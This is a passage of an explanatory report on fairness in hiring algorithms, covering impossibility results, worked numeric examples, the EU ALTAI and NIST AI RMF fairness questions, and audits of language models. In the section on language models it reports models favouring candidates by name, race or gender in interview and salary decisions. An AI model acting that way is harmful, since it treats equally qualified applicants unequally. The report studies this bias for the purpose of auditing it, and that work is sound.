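Few developers need the rates to be exactly equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction as the permitted differences shrink towards zero. This does not establish how far the data can be from either condition under a tolerance of, say, five percentage points.

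Allowing small differences between groups can make it possible to satisfy three fairness measures at once, according to *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023). Bell, Bynum and colleagues used a computer program to count the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value that two groups could have for each pair of base rates. When these measures had to be equal across the groups, solutions existed only where the base rates were also equal. When the measures could differ by up to five percentage points, there were many solutions as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. The paper describes base rate differences of 10 to 15 points as common.

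They then looked for solutions in five real datasets. For employment in New York, where the rates for men and women differed by about four percentage points, they found suitable selections at every list length they tried. For diabetes risk, where the rates differed by 45 points, they found them only for lists covering 5 to 10% of patients. For a Ukrainian-language exam they found none, although the rates for boys and girls differed by only six points. The outcome there was rare, at 7% overall, and solutions are scarcer when base rates are far from 50%. The search used the true outcomes, so it shows whether a suitable selection exists, but a developer who has only application forms may not be able to find it.

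In the hiring example, the base rates differ by 30 points, and the original tool fails even with a five-point tolerance. If group A's rates stay the same, group B's TPR could rise to 0.85 and its FPR fall to 0.15. B's PPV would then be 170 / 290, or 0.59, still far below A's 0.8.

A much more accurate tool could keep the differences in true positive rate, false positive rate and PPV below five percentage points. Suppose it selects 400 qualified and 20 unqualified people from A, and 160 qualified and 16 unqualified people from B. The true positive rates are both 0.8, the false positive rates are 0.04 and 0.02, and the PPVs are 0.95 and 0.91. But A's false positive rate is twice B's, which a tolerance in percentage points does not capture, and the selection ratio is only 0.42. As accuracy increases, a tool can come closer to satisfying both equalized odds and predictive parity, but the selection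 ratio moves towards the ratio of the base rates, which is 0.4.

Developers can also adjust a finished tool's decisions to reduce several differences at once. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) devised a way to find the best compromise between demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity when small violations of each are acceptable. In their experiments it improved fairness on these measures with little loss of performance, but someone still has to decide how large a violation is acceptable.

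### What the formulas take for granted

The calculations above treat "qualified" as a known fact, but the employer gets ratings only for the people it hires. If it hired everyone it selected, it could eventually learn that 400 of the 500 people from A and 160 of the 320 from B were qualified, but not that it had rejected 100 qualified people from A and 40 from B. It could therefore check predictive parity from its own records, but not equal opportunity or equalized odds. To check those, it would need some evidence about rejected applicants, for instance from hiring a random sample of them.

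Missing outcomes can also make equally good groups look different. *AI Fairness* (Bateni, Chan and Eitel-Porter, 2022) describes a university whose domestic and international applicants are equally good. The admissions staff know less about foreign qualifications, so they more often admit weak international applicants and reject strong ones. They later see that more of the international students they admitted have failed, but they cannot see that some of those they rejected would have succeeded. They conclude that international applicants are weaker and reject more of them. A tool trained on those records would also underrate international applicants, even though nobody was prejudiced.

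Wrong labels are worse, because a tool can pass every fairness test that relies on them. Suppose 500 people in group B are qualified, but managers rate only 200 of them as qualified. The tool selects 160 of those 200. It also selects 60 of the other 300, the same rate as for everyone else rated unqualified. Measured against the ratings, B's true positive rate is still 0.8, but the actual rate is 220 / 500, or 0.44, barely more than half of A's. Demographic parity would have shown a problem here, since it does not depend on the ratings.

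The formulas also require the developer to know who belongs to which group. Applicants may not state their ethnicity or disability, and the groups a developer chooses can hide differences between smaller groups within them. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool selects 60 majority men, 40 majority women, 40 minority men and 60 minority women. Men and women have equal selection rates, as do the majority and the minority, yet the rate for majority women and minority men is 40%, compared with 60% for the other two groups. Bell and colleagues show that base rates differ at least as much between such combined groups as between the broader ones, and usually more, which makes the measures harder to reconcile.

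Finally, most of the formulas assume a yes-or-no decision. A score has no false positive rate until somebody sets a cut-off, and a tool that satisfies equalized odds at a cut-off of 70 may not satisfy it at 85. The developer's test results may therefore not apply if the employer uses a different cut-off.

### Language models that judge applicants

A language model may summarise a résumé, suggest a salary or write a recommendation, and none of these outputs is simply right or wrong. Testers therefore often use a method from field experiments on human employers. They give the model two versions of the same application that differ only in a sign of identity, such as the name, and compare the outputs. The test needs no record of who performed well, and it comes close to individual fairness because the two applicants are identical in every way that should matter. However, it can miss disparities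 between groups. A model that marks down employment gaps will treat a woman and a man alike if their résumés have the same gap, but may still disadvantage women in a real pool of applicants if more women have gaps.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran such a test on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. It used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US, with four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen.

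The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, returned a yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. In an earlier field experiment with 108 large US companies, human recruiters had favoured White names by 1.6 points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine of them favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. With so many models tested, two of those nine results could be due to chance. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

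Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, probably because developers changed the training that follows the initial learning from text. Only one model represents the older generation, so the reversal is less certain than the individual gaps, which are hard to attribute to chance. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers within 1,396 pairs, favoring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. McNemar's test, which considers only such pairs, gives a value of about 186, compared with the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

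The gaps are nevertheless small by the standard of the four-fifths rule. Even the largest, 5.80 points in favour of women, would break the rule only if the model answered yes for fewer than 29% of women. The split pairs are more troubling from an individual's point of view. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest racial gap, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Many of these differences cancelled out in the average, but each rejected fictitious candidate had the same qualifications as the one who was accepted.

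The results can also depend on what the tester asks the model to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. All five gave the male versions higher average salaries in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The job lists differed only slightly in how managerial they were. The recommendations described women with more words for warmth and fewer for agency, such as decisiveness.

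A developer that looked only at interview decisions could therefore conclude that newer models favour women, while one that looked at salaries could conclude that they favour men. The two studies used different résumés and partly different models. Keita's team had added stereotyped descriptions to theirs, so that a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". In a separate test on 300 résumés, they gave the male and female versions the same descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing the senior expert. The differences in warmth and agency came mostly from the words the researchers had added to the résumés. Without this test, Keita's team would have greatly overstated the effect of gender on the recommendations.

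The wording of a job advertisement can also affect scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that, in tests of six freely downloadable models, women received lower recommendation scores when an advertisement used "agentic" language, which stresses drive and assertiveness. More communal language partly reversed the penalty. A tool that shows no gender gap when its developer tests it on neutral advertisements could therefore produce one with an employer's own advertisements.

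## What the EU Assessment List asks about discrimination and fairness

Requirement 5 of the Assessment List, "Diversity, Non-discrimination and Fairness", groups its questions under three headings: avoidance of unfair bias, accessibility and universal design, and stakeholder participation. The questions, reprinted in *Accountability*, do not name any fairness measure, and the Assessment List gives no rule for choosing between measures that conflict. The European Commission promises "a set of concrete steps for self-assessment" in *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), the page that links to the official text. The steps are fairly concrete for accessibility, where an organisation can test its system against published standards, but the organisation has to supply its own standard for fairness between groups.

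The expert group introduces the requirement by warning that "inadvertent historic bias", incomplete data and bad governance can lead to direct or indirect discrimination. It advises organisations to remove identifiable and discriminatory bias, where possible, when they collect data. For example, the developer of a hiring tool could leave out ratings from a manager known to mark women down, but could do little at this stage about prejudice that nobody had noticed.

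### Avoidance of unfair bias

The expert group first asks whether the organisation has a strategy or a set of procedures to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, both in the input data and in the design of the algorithm. For example, the developer might require two people to check every item on the application form for hidden links to sex or disability before the program may use it. The group does not say what the procedures should contain, so a single page of them might be enough to answer yes.

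The next question is whether the organisation considered the diversity and representativeness of users and subjects in the data. The developer could truthfully answer yes even if it counted its records, found only a dozen employees with foreign degrees, and changed nothing. The list repeats the question a few lines later with "where relevant" in front of it, although the group had set out to remove duplicates.

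Three related questions demand more work:

- *Did the organisation test for specific target groups or problematic use cases?* The developer would have to run the tool on, say, applicants over 55 and look at the results separately. The group does not specify which groups to test or how many people each test should include, so a developer that tested one group could answer yes.
- *Did it research and use state-of-the-art, publicly available tools to understand the data, model and performance?* Free software can calculate many fairness measures at once, but somebody still has to decide which results matter.
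- *Did it assess and put in place processes to test and monitor for bias throughout the system's life?* This is harder for a developer that sells its tool, because the employer holds the data on new applicants. To answer yes truthfully, the developer would probably need an agreement with the employer to share results.

This group of questions also covers whether the organisation has run educational or awareness initiatives so that designers and developers know what bias they might introduce. Another question is whether the organisation has a mechanism for flagging bias, discrimination or poor performance, with clear steps on how to raise an issue and with whom. An internal email address might be enough, since the group does not specify here that applicants must be able to use the mechanism.

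The list also asks whether the organisation identified subjects whom the system could affect directly or indirectly, "in addition to the (end-)users and/or subjects". Read literally, this asks for subjects in addition to subjects, so the group presumably means people beyond the obvious ones. For the hiring tool, these might include an applicant's family, or current employees who will work with whoever the tool selects.

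None of these questions requires the organisation to attach a test report, list the groups it tested or give a result. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) describes the list's requirements as auditable. An auditor could check that the procedures exist and that somebody ran the tests, but Requirement 5 gives the auditor no basis for deciding whether the results were good enough.

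### The questions about the definition of fairness

The last group of questions under the heading of unfair bias concerns the organisation's definition of fairness. It begins, "Is your definition of fairness commonly used". The word "your" implies that the organisation has its own definition, so an organisation that has never chosen one can hardly give a sensible answer.

The sentence continues "and implemented in any phase of the process of setting up the AI system", which makes "commonly used" ambiguous. It could mean that other organisations also use the definition, or that all the organisation's own teams do. "Any phase" could mean every phase or at least one. A developer whose data scientists applied the definition once, in a final test, could answer yes on the weakest reading. The strongest reading would require a definition that is well established in the field and guided everything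 from data collection to the choice of cut-off.

Even on the strongest reading, the question rules out very little, because demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity are all in common use. It would mainly exclude a definition that a company invented to suit its own product, and it might also count against a new measure that was better than the existing ones.

The second question is whether the organisation considered other definitions before choosing. A careful developer would calculate several measures for its tool, see where they disagree and write down why it preferred one. But the group does not ask for reasons, so a careless developer could also answer yes after reading a list of measures and keeping the one it had already picked.

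The third question is whether the organisation consulted the affected communities about the "correct definition of fairness". It is the only one of the five that involves people outside the organisation. To answer yes, a developer would have to explain its options to people who may not know what a false positive rate is. It might describe two possible tools, one that gives equally qualified people the same chance and another that invites the same share of each group, and ask which seems fairer and why.

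The group follows "impacted communities" with "i.e. representatives of elderly persons or persons with disabilities". Since "i.e." means "that is", a literal reader would consult only these two groups and leave out women and ethnic minorities. The group probably meant "for example". The word "correct" is also odd straight after a question about alternatives, because it suggests that there is one right definition. Communities may well disagree about which definition to use. In the earlier example, where half of group A and a fifth of group B were qualified, people from B might prefer equal selection rates, while people from A might object that this would give many interviews to unqualified applicants. A developer would still have consulted both groups even if it followed neither's preference.

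The group's fourth question is whether the organisation ensured "a quantitative analysis or metrics to measure and test the applied definition of fairness". This comes closest to a demand for evidence. A developer that defined fairness only as "treating everyone with respect" would have trouble answering yes, because it would first have to turn that idea into something it could measure. But the question covers only whether a test exists, so a developer could measure a large gap between men and women, do nothing about it, and still truthfully answer yes.

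The fifth question is whether the organisation established mechanisms to ensure fairness. That developer should have to answer no, because a company that ignores its own test results has not ensured fairness. However, fairness here can only mean fairness as the organisation has defined it, and the group does not say how small a gap must be for the organisation to have achieved it.

Suppose two developers each build the hiring tool from the earlier example, which selects 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 320 of the 1,000 in group B. The first has chosen equalized odds as its definition of fairness, and the second has chosen demographic parity. Each considers the other definition and consults community representatives. The first developer measures the error rates, finds no gap and leaves the tool as it is. The second finds a gap of 18 percentage points in selection rates and changes the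 cut-offs until the rates match. If it still selects 500 people from group A, it has to select 180 more from group B.

Both developers can honestly answer yes to all five questions, but whether those 180 people get an interview depends on which developer the employer buys from. The expert group's questions do not determine what each developer should choose, though they could improve how it chooses, for instance by exposing it to objections it had not thought of.

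### How the wording changed after the trial

The 2019 trial version, which *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* quotes, contained most of the same questions about bias. The table gives the main differences.

| Subject | 2019 trial version | 2020 final version |
|---|---|---|
| Having a definition of fairness | Did the organisation ensure an "adequate working definition"? | Takes a definition for granted |
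| Other definitions | Did it consider them? | Same question |
| Affected communities | No question about the definition | Did it consult them about the definition? |
| Analysis or metrics | Did it ensure them? | Same question |
| Mechanisms to ensure fairness | Did it establish them, and did it consider others? | Did it establish them? |
| Different decisions under the same conditions | Three questions | None under Requirement 5 |
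| Limits of the datasets | Did it assess and acknowledge them? | An example within the question on monitoring |
| Flagging problems | Can "others" do so, depending on the use case? | Is there a mechanism? |
| Educating designers and developers | No question | Did it put initiatives in place? |

Dropping "adequate" fits the aim of the High-Level Expert Group on AI to use fewer vague adjectives. But it was the only word in the trial questions that concerned the quality of the definition, rather than its popularity or how the organisation had chosen it. In 2019 a developer without a definition would have had to answer no, whereas the final version has no question to which such a developer would obviously answer no.

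The consultation question partly makes up for this, because outsiders can object to a poor definition. It is also the clearest improvement for the people a system affects, because an organisation could have answered all the trial version's questions about its definition without speaking to anyone outside the organisation.

The three deleted questions were about what the group called decision variability. The organisation had to assess whether the system could reach different decisions under the same conditions, consider the causes, and set up a way to assess the effect on fundamental rights. These questions come closer to individual fairness than anything in the final Requirement 5. If a language model recommends a candidate on Monday and rejects the identical résumé on Tuesday, the candidate has a reasonable complaint, even if the model does this equally often to men and women. The group's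 ethics guidelines cover reproducibility under a different requirement, technical robustness and safety, so a team that works only on fairness might overlook it.

### Accessibility and universal design

The group asks, under its second heading, whether the organisation ensured that the system "corresponds to the variety of preferences and abilities in society". No developer could say yes to this question taken literally, because people's preferences vary too much for any system to match them all. The questions that follow are more practical.

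The organisation should assess whether people with disabilities, special needs or a risk of exclusion can use the interface. It should also ensure that the interface and information about the system work with assistive technology such as screen readers. During planning and development, it should involve or consult people who need such technology. The developer of the hiring tool could ask blind applicants to complete the form with their own screen readers, and could record where they get stuck. This would have caught the fault that made a blind applicant give up halfway in the earlier case.

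The group also asks whether the organisation took Universal Design principles into account at every step, "if applicable". Universal Design means making a product usable by as many people as possible from the start, so that fewer need a special version. The footnotes link to accessibility standards, including ISO 9241-171 on accessible software. A developer can check its form against such a standard to find which parts fail. The questions on unfair bias have no comparable footnote, so the developer gets more help in testing the form than in testing whom the tool rejects.

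The last questions under the accessibility heading cover much more than interfaces. The Assessment List asks whether the organisation considered the system's impact on users and subjects, whether the team engaged with the people it expected to use the system, and whether the organisation assessed if some groups "might be disproportionately affected by the outcomes of the AI system". This last question is the one in Requirement 5 that most resembles the legal tests for indirect discrimination and disparate impact. A company that gives the whole accessibility heading to its interface designers could easily send this question to the wrong people.

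To answer yes, the developer has to look for groups that might do badly, for instance by checking whether a penalty for employment gaps would affect women more. The developer does not have to remove or justify the penalty. It also does not need results from real applicants, because the question concerns groups that "might be" affected, and a team can discuss those groups before the tool exists.

Finally, the organisation should have assessed the risk of unfairness to the communities that users and subjects belong to. For example, if a hiring tool rejected nearly everybody from one local college, students there might stop applying even for jobs they could do well. A test that covers only applicants would miss this.

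### Stakeholder participation

The only question under the third heading is the one about considering a mechanism for wide participation. Above it, the group makes more ambitious recommendations: consulting people whom the system may affect throughout its life, seeking regular feedback after deployment, and setting up longer-term ways for them to take part. Its example is informing and consulting workers throughout the process of introducing AI at their organisation.

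Applicants have less opportunity to take part than workers do. They have no trade union at a company that has not hired them, and most will deal with the company only once. A developer that wanted applicants' views would have to seek them out, perhaps through job centres or disability organisations. The question gives developers little reason to do this, since considering the idea is enough to satisfy it.

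### Related questions elsewhere in the list

Discrimination also comes up in the fundamental rights assessment that precedes the seven requirements. For its opening question, whether the system might discriminate, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Fundamental Rights* lists grounds that include:

- sex, age, disability, sexual orientation and genetic features
- race, colour, ethnic or social origin, language and membership of a national minority
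- religion or belief, and political or other opinion
- property and birth

The list of grounds is explicitly non-exhaustive and is longer than the one in the EU's employment directives, which do not cover property, for example. An honest developer of a hiring tool would probably answer yes, because almost any such tool could discriminate on one of these grounds. Unlike in most of Requirement 5, a yes here indicates a problem. The Assessment List then asks whether the organisation has processes to test and monitor for discrimination during development, deployment and use, and whether it has processes to "address and rectify" discrimination. The second question goes further than the monitoring questions in Requirement 5, because it concerns correcting problems, not just finding them.

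The other relevant questions are under Requirement 7, accountability. The group writes that organisations should acknowledge trade-offs explicitly, evaluate the risk these pose to safety and ethical principles, and document their decisions and the reasons for them. It then asks whether the organisation has a process for monitoring its adherence to the list. It also asks whether this process includes recording conflicts between the other six requirements, or between ethical principles, and explaining the trade-offs made.

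This covers some decisions about fairness. For example, a developer may want applicants' ethnicity in order to test for bias, while the privacy requirement gives it a reason not to collect such data. The developer should record that conflict and how it resolved it. But equalized odds and demographic parity both fall under Requirement 5 and the ethical principle of fairness, so on a literal reading the developer does not have to record a conflict between them. A developer that followed the spirit of the group's general advice on trade-offs would still record what it gave up by choosing one measure over the other.

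Reports of bias come up again under accountability. Requirement 5 does not specify who can flag a problem, but the accountability question lists third parties such as suppliers, users, subjects, distributors and workers. The group also asks whether their reports lead the organisation to revise its risk management. It writes that whistle-blowers, trade unions and other organisations need protection when they report legitimate concerns, but does not ask whether they get it.

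For systems that can harm individuals, the group asks whether the organisation has put "redress by design" in place, meaning built-in ways to find and correct wrong decisions. An organisation that has only considered the idea could not justify answering yes. The developer of a hiring tool, for example, might store the information behind each rejection, let applicants correct mistakes in it, and have a recruiter reconsider the case while the job is still open. This could help a wrongly rejected applicant, whatever fairness measure the developer had chosen.

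### What the web tool gives back

The self-ratings in the web version run from 0 for "non-existing" to 4 for "fully adequate", according to Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023), in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*. The tool shows the results as a spider diagram, with one axis for each requirement, alongside the recommendations.

In *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) point out that users of the tool cannot see how much each question contributes to the scores in the diagram or what happens to the answers they type in. They also criticise the tool for leaving the fundamental rights assessment out of the scores. A company could therefore find a serious risk of discrimination in that assessment and still get a favourable diagram.

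The relation between scores and recommendations is also puzzling. Rajamäki and colleagues report that a high score goes with many recommendations, although one would expect a low score to bring more of them. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports lower scores for two requirements but no recommendations for either, and suggests that limitations of the tool may be the reason.

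The recommendations on fairness are largely the list's questions reworded as instructions. Rajamäki's team assessed three health technologies for older people and obtained 43 recommendations under Requirement 5, more than under any other requirement. Some were to define fairness, consult affected communities about the definition and establish metrics to test it, without specifying which metrics to use.

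Deployers may lack the information they need to answer these questions. In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud assessed a product that a company had bought from a supplier. The ALTAI tool has no "don't know" option, so they had to guess when they lacked information about the product. An employer that buys a hiring tool may not know how the developer defined fairness, and would then have to guess whether the definition was commonly used and whether the developer had considered others. Tokas and colleagues also could not trace recommendations back to the answers that triggered them, so the employer might not discover which of its guesses had affected the recommendations.

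### Later checklists built on Requirement 5

Rajamäki and colleagues found the tool's recommendations long, repetitive and hard to apply, so they wrote a shorter list. It has 14 items on fairness, such as assessing disproportionate effects on individuals and groups and continuously measuring the risk of bias. They recommend only "widely accepted" definitions of fairness. This is simpler than the original questions, but it omits the comparison with other definitions, which might have led a developer to notice that several widely accepted definitions conflict.

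Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) make a more detailed attempt in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, a training framework for engineers, ethics reviewers, policymakers and students. Trainees use a checklist to find ethical problems, match the problems to the seven requirements, and then choose from a portfolio of 119 measures, which are actions rather than formulas for fairness. Academic and industrial partners in the EU-funded AIOLIA project proposed these actions while working on real uses of AI.

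The checklist has just three questions on fairness. They concern whether the dataset represents all relevant groups fairly, whether the system is likely to cause discrimination, and whether generative AI has safeguards against hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. The portfolio contains much more, with 13 actions for Requirement 5, numbered MS78 to MS90:

- *Diversity and representativeness (MS78 to MS82).* The organisation assesses its data alongside "relevant fairness metrics", looks for underrepresented cases, considers how characteristics combine, takes in several stakeholders' views of fairness, and communicates the limits of its data.
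- *Assessment of fairness (MS83 to MS86).* It checks fairness across different inputs, compares decisions in similar cases and over time, reviews outputs for unintended disparate impacts, and guards against unfair or stigmatising profiling.
- *Monitoring and correction (MS87 to MS90).* It monitors outputs for new bias, takes corrective action when it finds some, holds focus groups on the sources of unfairness, and lets users challenge results.

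Several of these improve on the Assessment List. MS84, on consistency across comparable cases and over time, restores much of what the expert group deleted from Requirement 5 after the trial. MS88 links finding bias to action, such as changing the data or the organisation's practices. MS90 is too narrow because it mentions only users, and a rejected applicant does not use the hiring tool. Prégent and Grinbaum encourage trainees to rephrase the actions, so a team could extend MS90 to subjects.

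MS84 calls for "context-appropriate fairness criteria" and MS87 for "context-appropriate fairness indicators", but the portfolio does not specify which criteria or indicators suit which context. MS88 has a similar gap, because the portfolio sets no tolerance for differences between groups. A developer that finds a difference of three percentage points between men and women has to decide for itself whether this is bias or too small to matter.

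In one of the framework's exercises, a fictional company uses AI to score how easily a fraudster could trick each employee by email. The system gives a senior executive assistant a very high risk score, partly because she answers executives quickly and follows their instructions. Her manager then keeps her off a committee, and she has no way to appeal. Trainees could choose MS90 to let her appeal, and MS85 to look for disparate impacts on groups of employees.

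To carry out MS85, trainees would have to decide what to compare. If most of the assistants were women, trainees who compared average scores might find that women scored higher than men, because quick, obedient replies are part of an assistant's job. Trainees who compared only employees who had resisted the company's simulated scams might find a smaller gap, or none. Prégent and Grinbaum expect such disagreements and advise trainers to leave them unresolved if necessary, as long as the trainees give reasons for their choices.

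## What the NIST framework asks about fairness and harmful bias

NIST mentions fairness and bias in only one of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories, MEASURE 2.11. Under it, an organisation evaluates fairness and bias "as identified in the MAP function" and documents the results. The organisation has to use subcategories that apply to all kinds of risk to find out whom a system may harm, decide how much harm is acceptable and respond to test results. Some suggestions in the Playbook are much more specific about fairness than anything in the EU Assessment List.

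In the hiring example, the tool's penalty for employment gaps affects women more often than men, and the developer would have to deal with it at each step.

### GOVERN: the law and the team

Under GOVERN 1.1, the organisation understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that apply to its AI systems. The developer's lawyers would need to work out whether the penalty for gaps could count as disparate impact in the United States or indirect discrimination in the EU, and what evidence would justify it. NIST's Playbook chapter *Govern* cautions that tests for disparate impact do not apply uniformly across the law, so a result that satisfies one court or agency may not satisfy another.

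The chapter also warns that debiasing techniques that rely on demographic information could conflict with the legal ban on disparate treatment. Suppose the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70, and the developer lowers the cut-off to 62 for women to offset the penalty. If a man and a woman both score 66, she gets an interview and he doesn't, because of his sex. Title VII expressly forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for men and women, or for different races, on employment-related tests. The developer would run much less legal risk by removing the penalty for everyone, which would also help men with gaps.

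GOVERN 3 is about the people who manage the risks. Its heading gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", but only the first of its two subcategories concerns diversity. The second concerns the division of roles between people and AI. Under GOVERN 3.1, a team with varied demographics, disciplines and experience informs decisions about risk. In the Playbook, NIST suggests hiring policies that produce such a team, using outside experts where the staff lack knowledge, and protecting staff from reprisals when they raise concerns. A data scientist who spent three years at home with a child might question the penalty for gaps in employment before anyone had run a test.

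Evidence for this idea is mixed. NIST's Playbook cites *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), an experiment in which Bo Cowgill and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers write programs to predict people's performance in mathematics. Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. The researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs. However, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved them. If the same holds for teams, a diverse team is useful because its members make different mistakes, but the company benefits only if it combines their judgments.

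### MAP: affected groups and tolerance

Under MAP 1.1, the organisation records what a system is for, where it will run, which laws and norms apply, and what good or harm it could do. NIST's Playbook chapter *Map* suggests examining how changes in a system affect later decisions. It gives the example that changing a model's objective can alter how many candidates get job interviews. Suppose the developer switches from predicting managers' ratings to predicting who will stay for two years. If past employees with employment gaps had tended to leave sooner, the new tool would penalise gaps more heavily and select fewer women. The chapter also suggests considering alternatives to AI. An employer could, for instance, give every applicant a short sample of the work to do.

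NIST lists the EU Assessment List as a resource for MAP 1.3, which covers the organisation's goals for the technology. A developer that follows the NIST framework can therefore use the list's questions to consider whom its tool might affect.

Under MAP 5.1, organisations should estimate how likely and how serious each impact is. The evidence can come from the system's expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. Under MAP 5.2, organisations should have staff and practices for gathering such feedback regularly.

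The NIST Playbook describes a common way to rank impacts by multiplying likelihood by severity, which can push harms to small groups down the list. Suppose the developer rates both on a scale from 1 to 5. The penalty for gaps affects many applicants and does moderate damage, so it gets 5 × 3 = 15. A form that doesn't work with screen readers shuts blind applicants out completely, but few blind people apply, so it gets 1 × 5 = 5. But the harm is almost certain for a blind applicant, so if the developer rated likelihood for members of the affected group instead of for all applicants, the form would get 5 × 5 = 25 and go to the top of the list. Under the Playbook's formula, the organisation chooses which group to use.

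Under MAP 1.5, the organisation determines and records its risk tolerance, which NIST defines as the readiness to bear a risk to achieve one's objectives. This definition suits a company that risks its own money, but with a hiring tool, applicants bear most of the risk while the developer and the employer decide how much is acceptable.

The Playbook offers some protection against self-serving decisions about deployment. NIST suggests setting a maximum risk above which the organisation will not deploy a system or will withdraw it early. Decisions to go ahead can take stakeholders' feedback into account but should be independent of those stakeholders' financial or reputational interests. This independence is hard to achieve if the executive who makes the decision also has a sales target. NIST also writes that an organisation may consider not proceeding if mapping the risks is prohibitively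 difficult.

### MEASURE 1: choosing and reviewing the measures

Once the developer has listed the risks, it chooses ways to measure them. Under MEASURE 1.1, it starts with the most significant risks and documents any that it will not or cannot measure. NIST's Playbook chapter *Measure* suggests that the organisation also document its criteria for choosing each metric and any metrics it considered but did not use. This goes further than the EU Assessment List, whose questions about the definition of fairness do not cover the reasons for choosing it. A developer that followed the Playbook might write that it chose equal opportunity because the tool's worst error is rejecting qualified people, and that it decided against demographic parity because it lacked evidence to explain why base rates differed. An employer could challenge that reasoning before buying the tool.

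A metric that suited the tool at first may become unsuitable. Under MEASURE 1.2, the organisation regularly reassesses its metrics, using reports of errors and of potential impacts on communities. NIST suggests in the Playbook checking whether results from one setting hold in another and developing new metrics where the old ones fail. For example, the developer may have tested the tool on applicants for office jobs in one city, while an employer now uses it for remote jobs across the country.

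MEASURE 1.3 calls for assessments by people other than the system's developers. They can be independent assessors, but internal experts are enough. The organisation also consults affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company with a high tolerance could therefore decide it need not consult them, even though its tolerance makes it more likely to accept harm to them. The Playbook partly counters this by suggesting that the organisation check whether its testers have enough independence, resources and incentive to find problems.

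### MEASURE 2.11: evaluating fairness and bias

The words "as identified in the MAP function" limit what MEASURE 2.11 covers. If the developer listed only sex and ethnic origin under MAP, it can meet MEASURE 2.11 without checking whether the tool rejects older applicants. No subcategory under MAP mentions fairness or bias, so MAP does not specifically prompt the developer to look for them. MEASURE 3.1 and MANAGE 2.3 help a little because they cover risks that the developer did not anticipate, but the tool may already have rejected many people by the time such a risk is found.

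NIST also asks less of organisations on fairness than on safety. MEASURE 2.6 calls for an organisation to demonstrate that a system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed its tolerance, while MEASURE 2.11 only calls for it to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. A developer that finds a large gap between men and women can therefore achieve the MEASURE 2.11 outcome by documenting it, even if it does not reduce the gap.

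The Playbook makes up for much of this brevity with about two dozen suggested actions. The main one is a fairness assessment, in which the organisation identifies types of harm and the groups that might suffer them, measures the harms, and looks for differences that matter in context. NIST names five types of harm without giving examples. In hiring, they could look like this:

| Type of harm | Possible example |
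|---|---|
| Allocational | The tool invites fewer of the qualified women than of the qualified men |
| Representational | Its summaries describe men as leaders and women as helpers |
| Quality of service | It transcribes recorded interviews less accurately for people with a regional accent |
| Stereotyping | It suggests nursing to women and engineering to men with the same record |
| Erasure | The form has no way to enter a sign language as a first language |

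The categories overlap, since researchers usually count stereotyping and erasure as kinds of representational harm. They are still useful because standard fairness measures mostly detect harms in the first category. A developer that compared only selection rates would miss the biased summaries, even if recruiters read them before every interview.

#### Groups and their intersections

NIST suggests looking for harm across groups, within groups and where groups intersect, such as among older women from an ethnic minority. Affected communities should help decide which groups need separate analysis. The Playbook also covers biases that affect small groups or individuals.

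Combining characteristics quickly produces groups too small to test. With two sexes, six ethnic groups, four age bands and a yes-or-no record of disability, there are 2 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 96 combinations. If 2,000 people apply, the average combination contains about 21 of them, and many will contain nobody. If the developer tests each combination at the 5% significance level, it should expect about five false alarms even if the tool treats everyone alike. NIST suggests sensitivity analysis, which checks how much the results change under different assumptions. This would help the developer recognise a fragile result, but it cannot replace missing data. For the smallest groups, the developer may learn more from talking to applicants than from any calculation.

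#### The measures that NIST names

NIST suggests quantifying harm with a general fairness measure "if appropriate" together with custom measures for the context. Its examples of general measures are demographic parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity and statistical hypothesis tests. These examples do not include predictive parity or calibration, although the reference list includes Chouldechova's paper and another on whether fairness requires calibration.

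A second list in the Playbook mostly gives ways to express a gap as a single number. The table applies four of them to the earlier example of groups A and B. The last row uses hypothetical average scores of 65 and 59, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) of 15.

| Measure | What it compares | Group B minus group A |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | Selection rates | 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18 |
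| Equal opportunity difference | True positive rates | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 |
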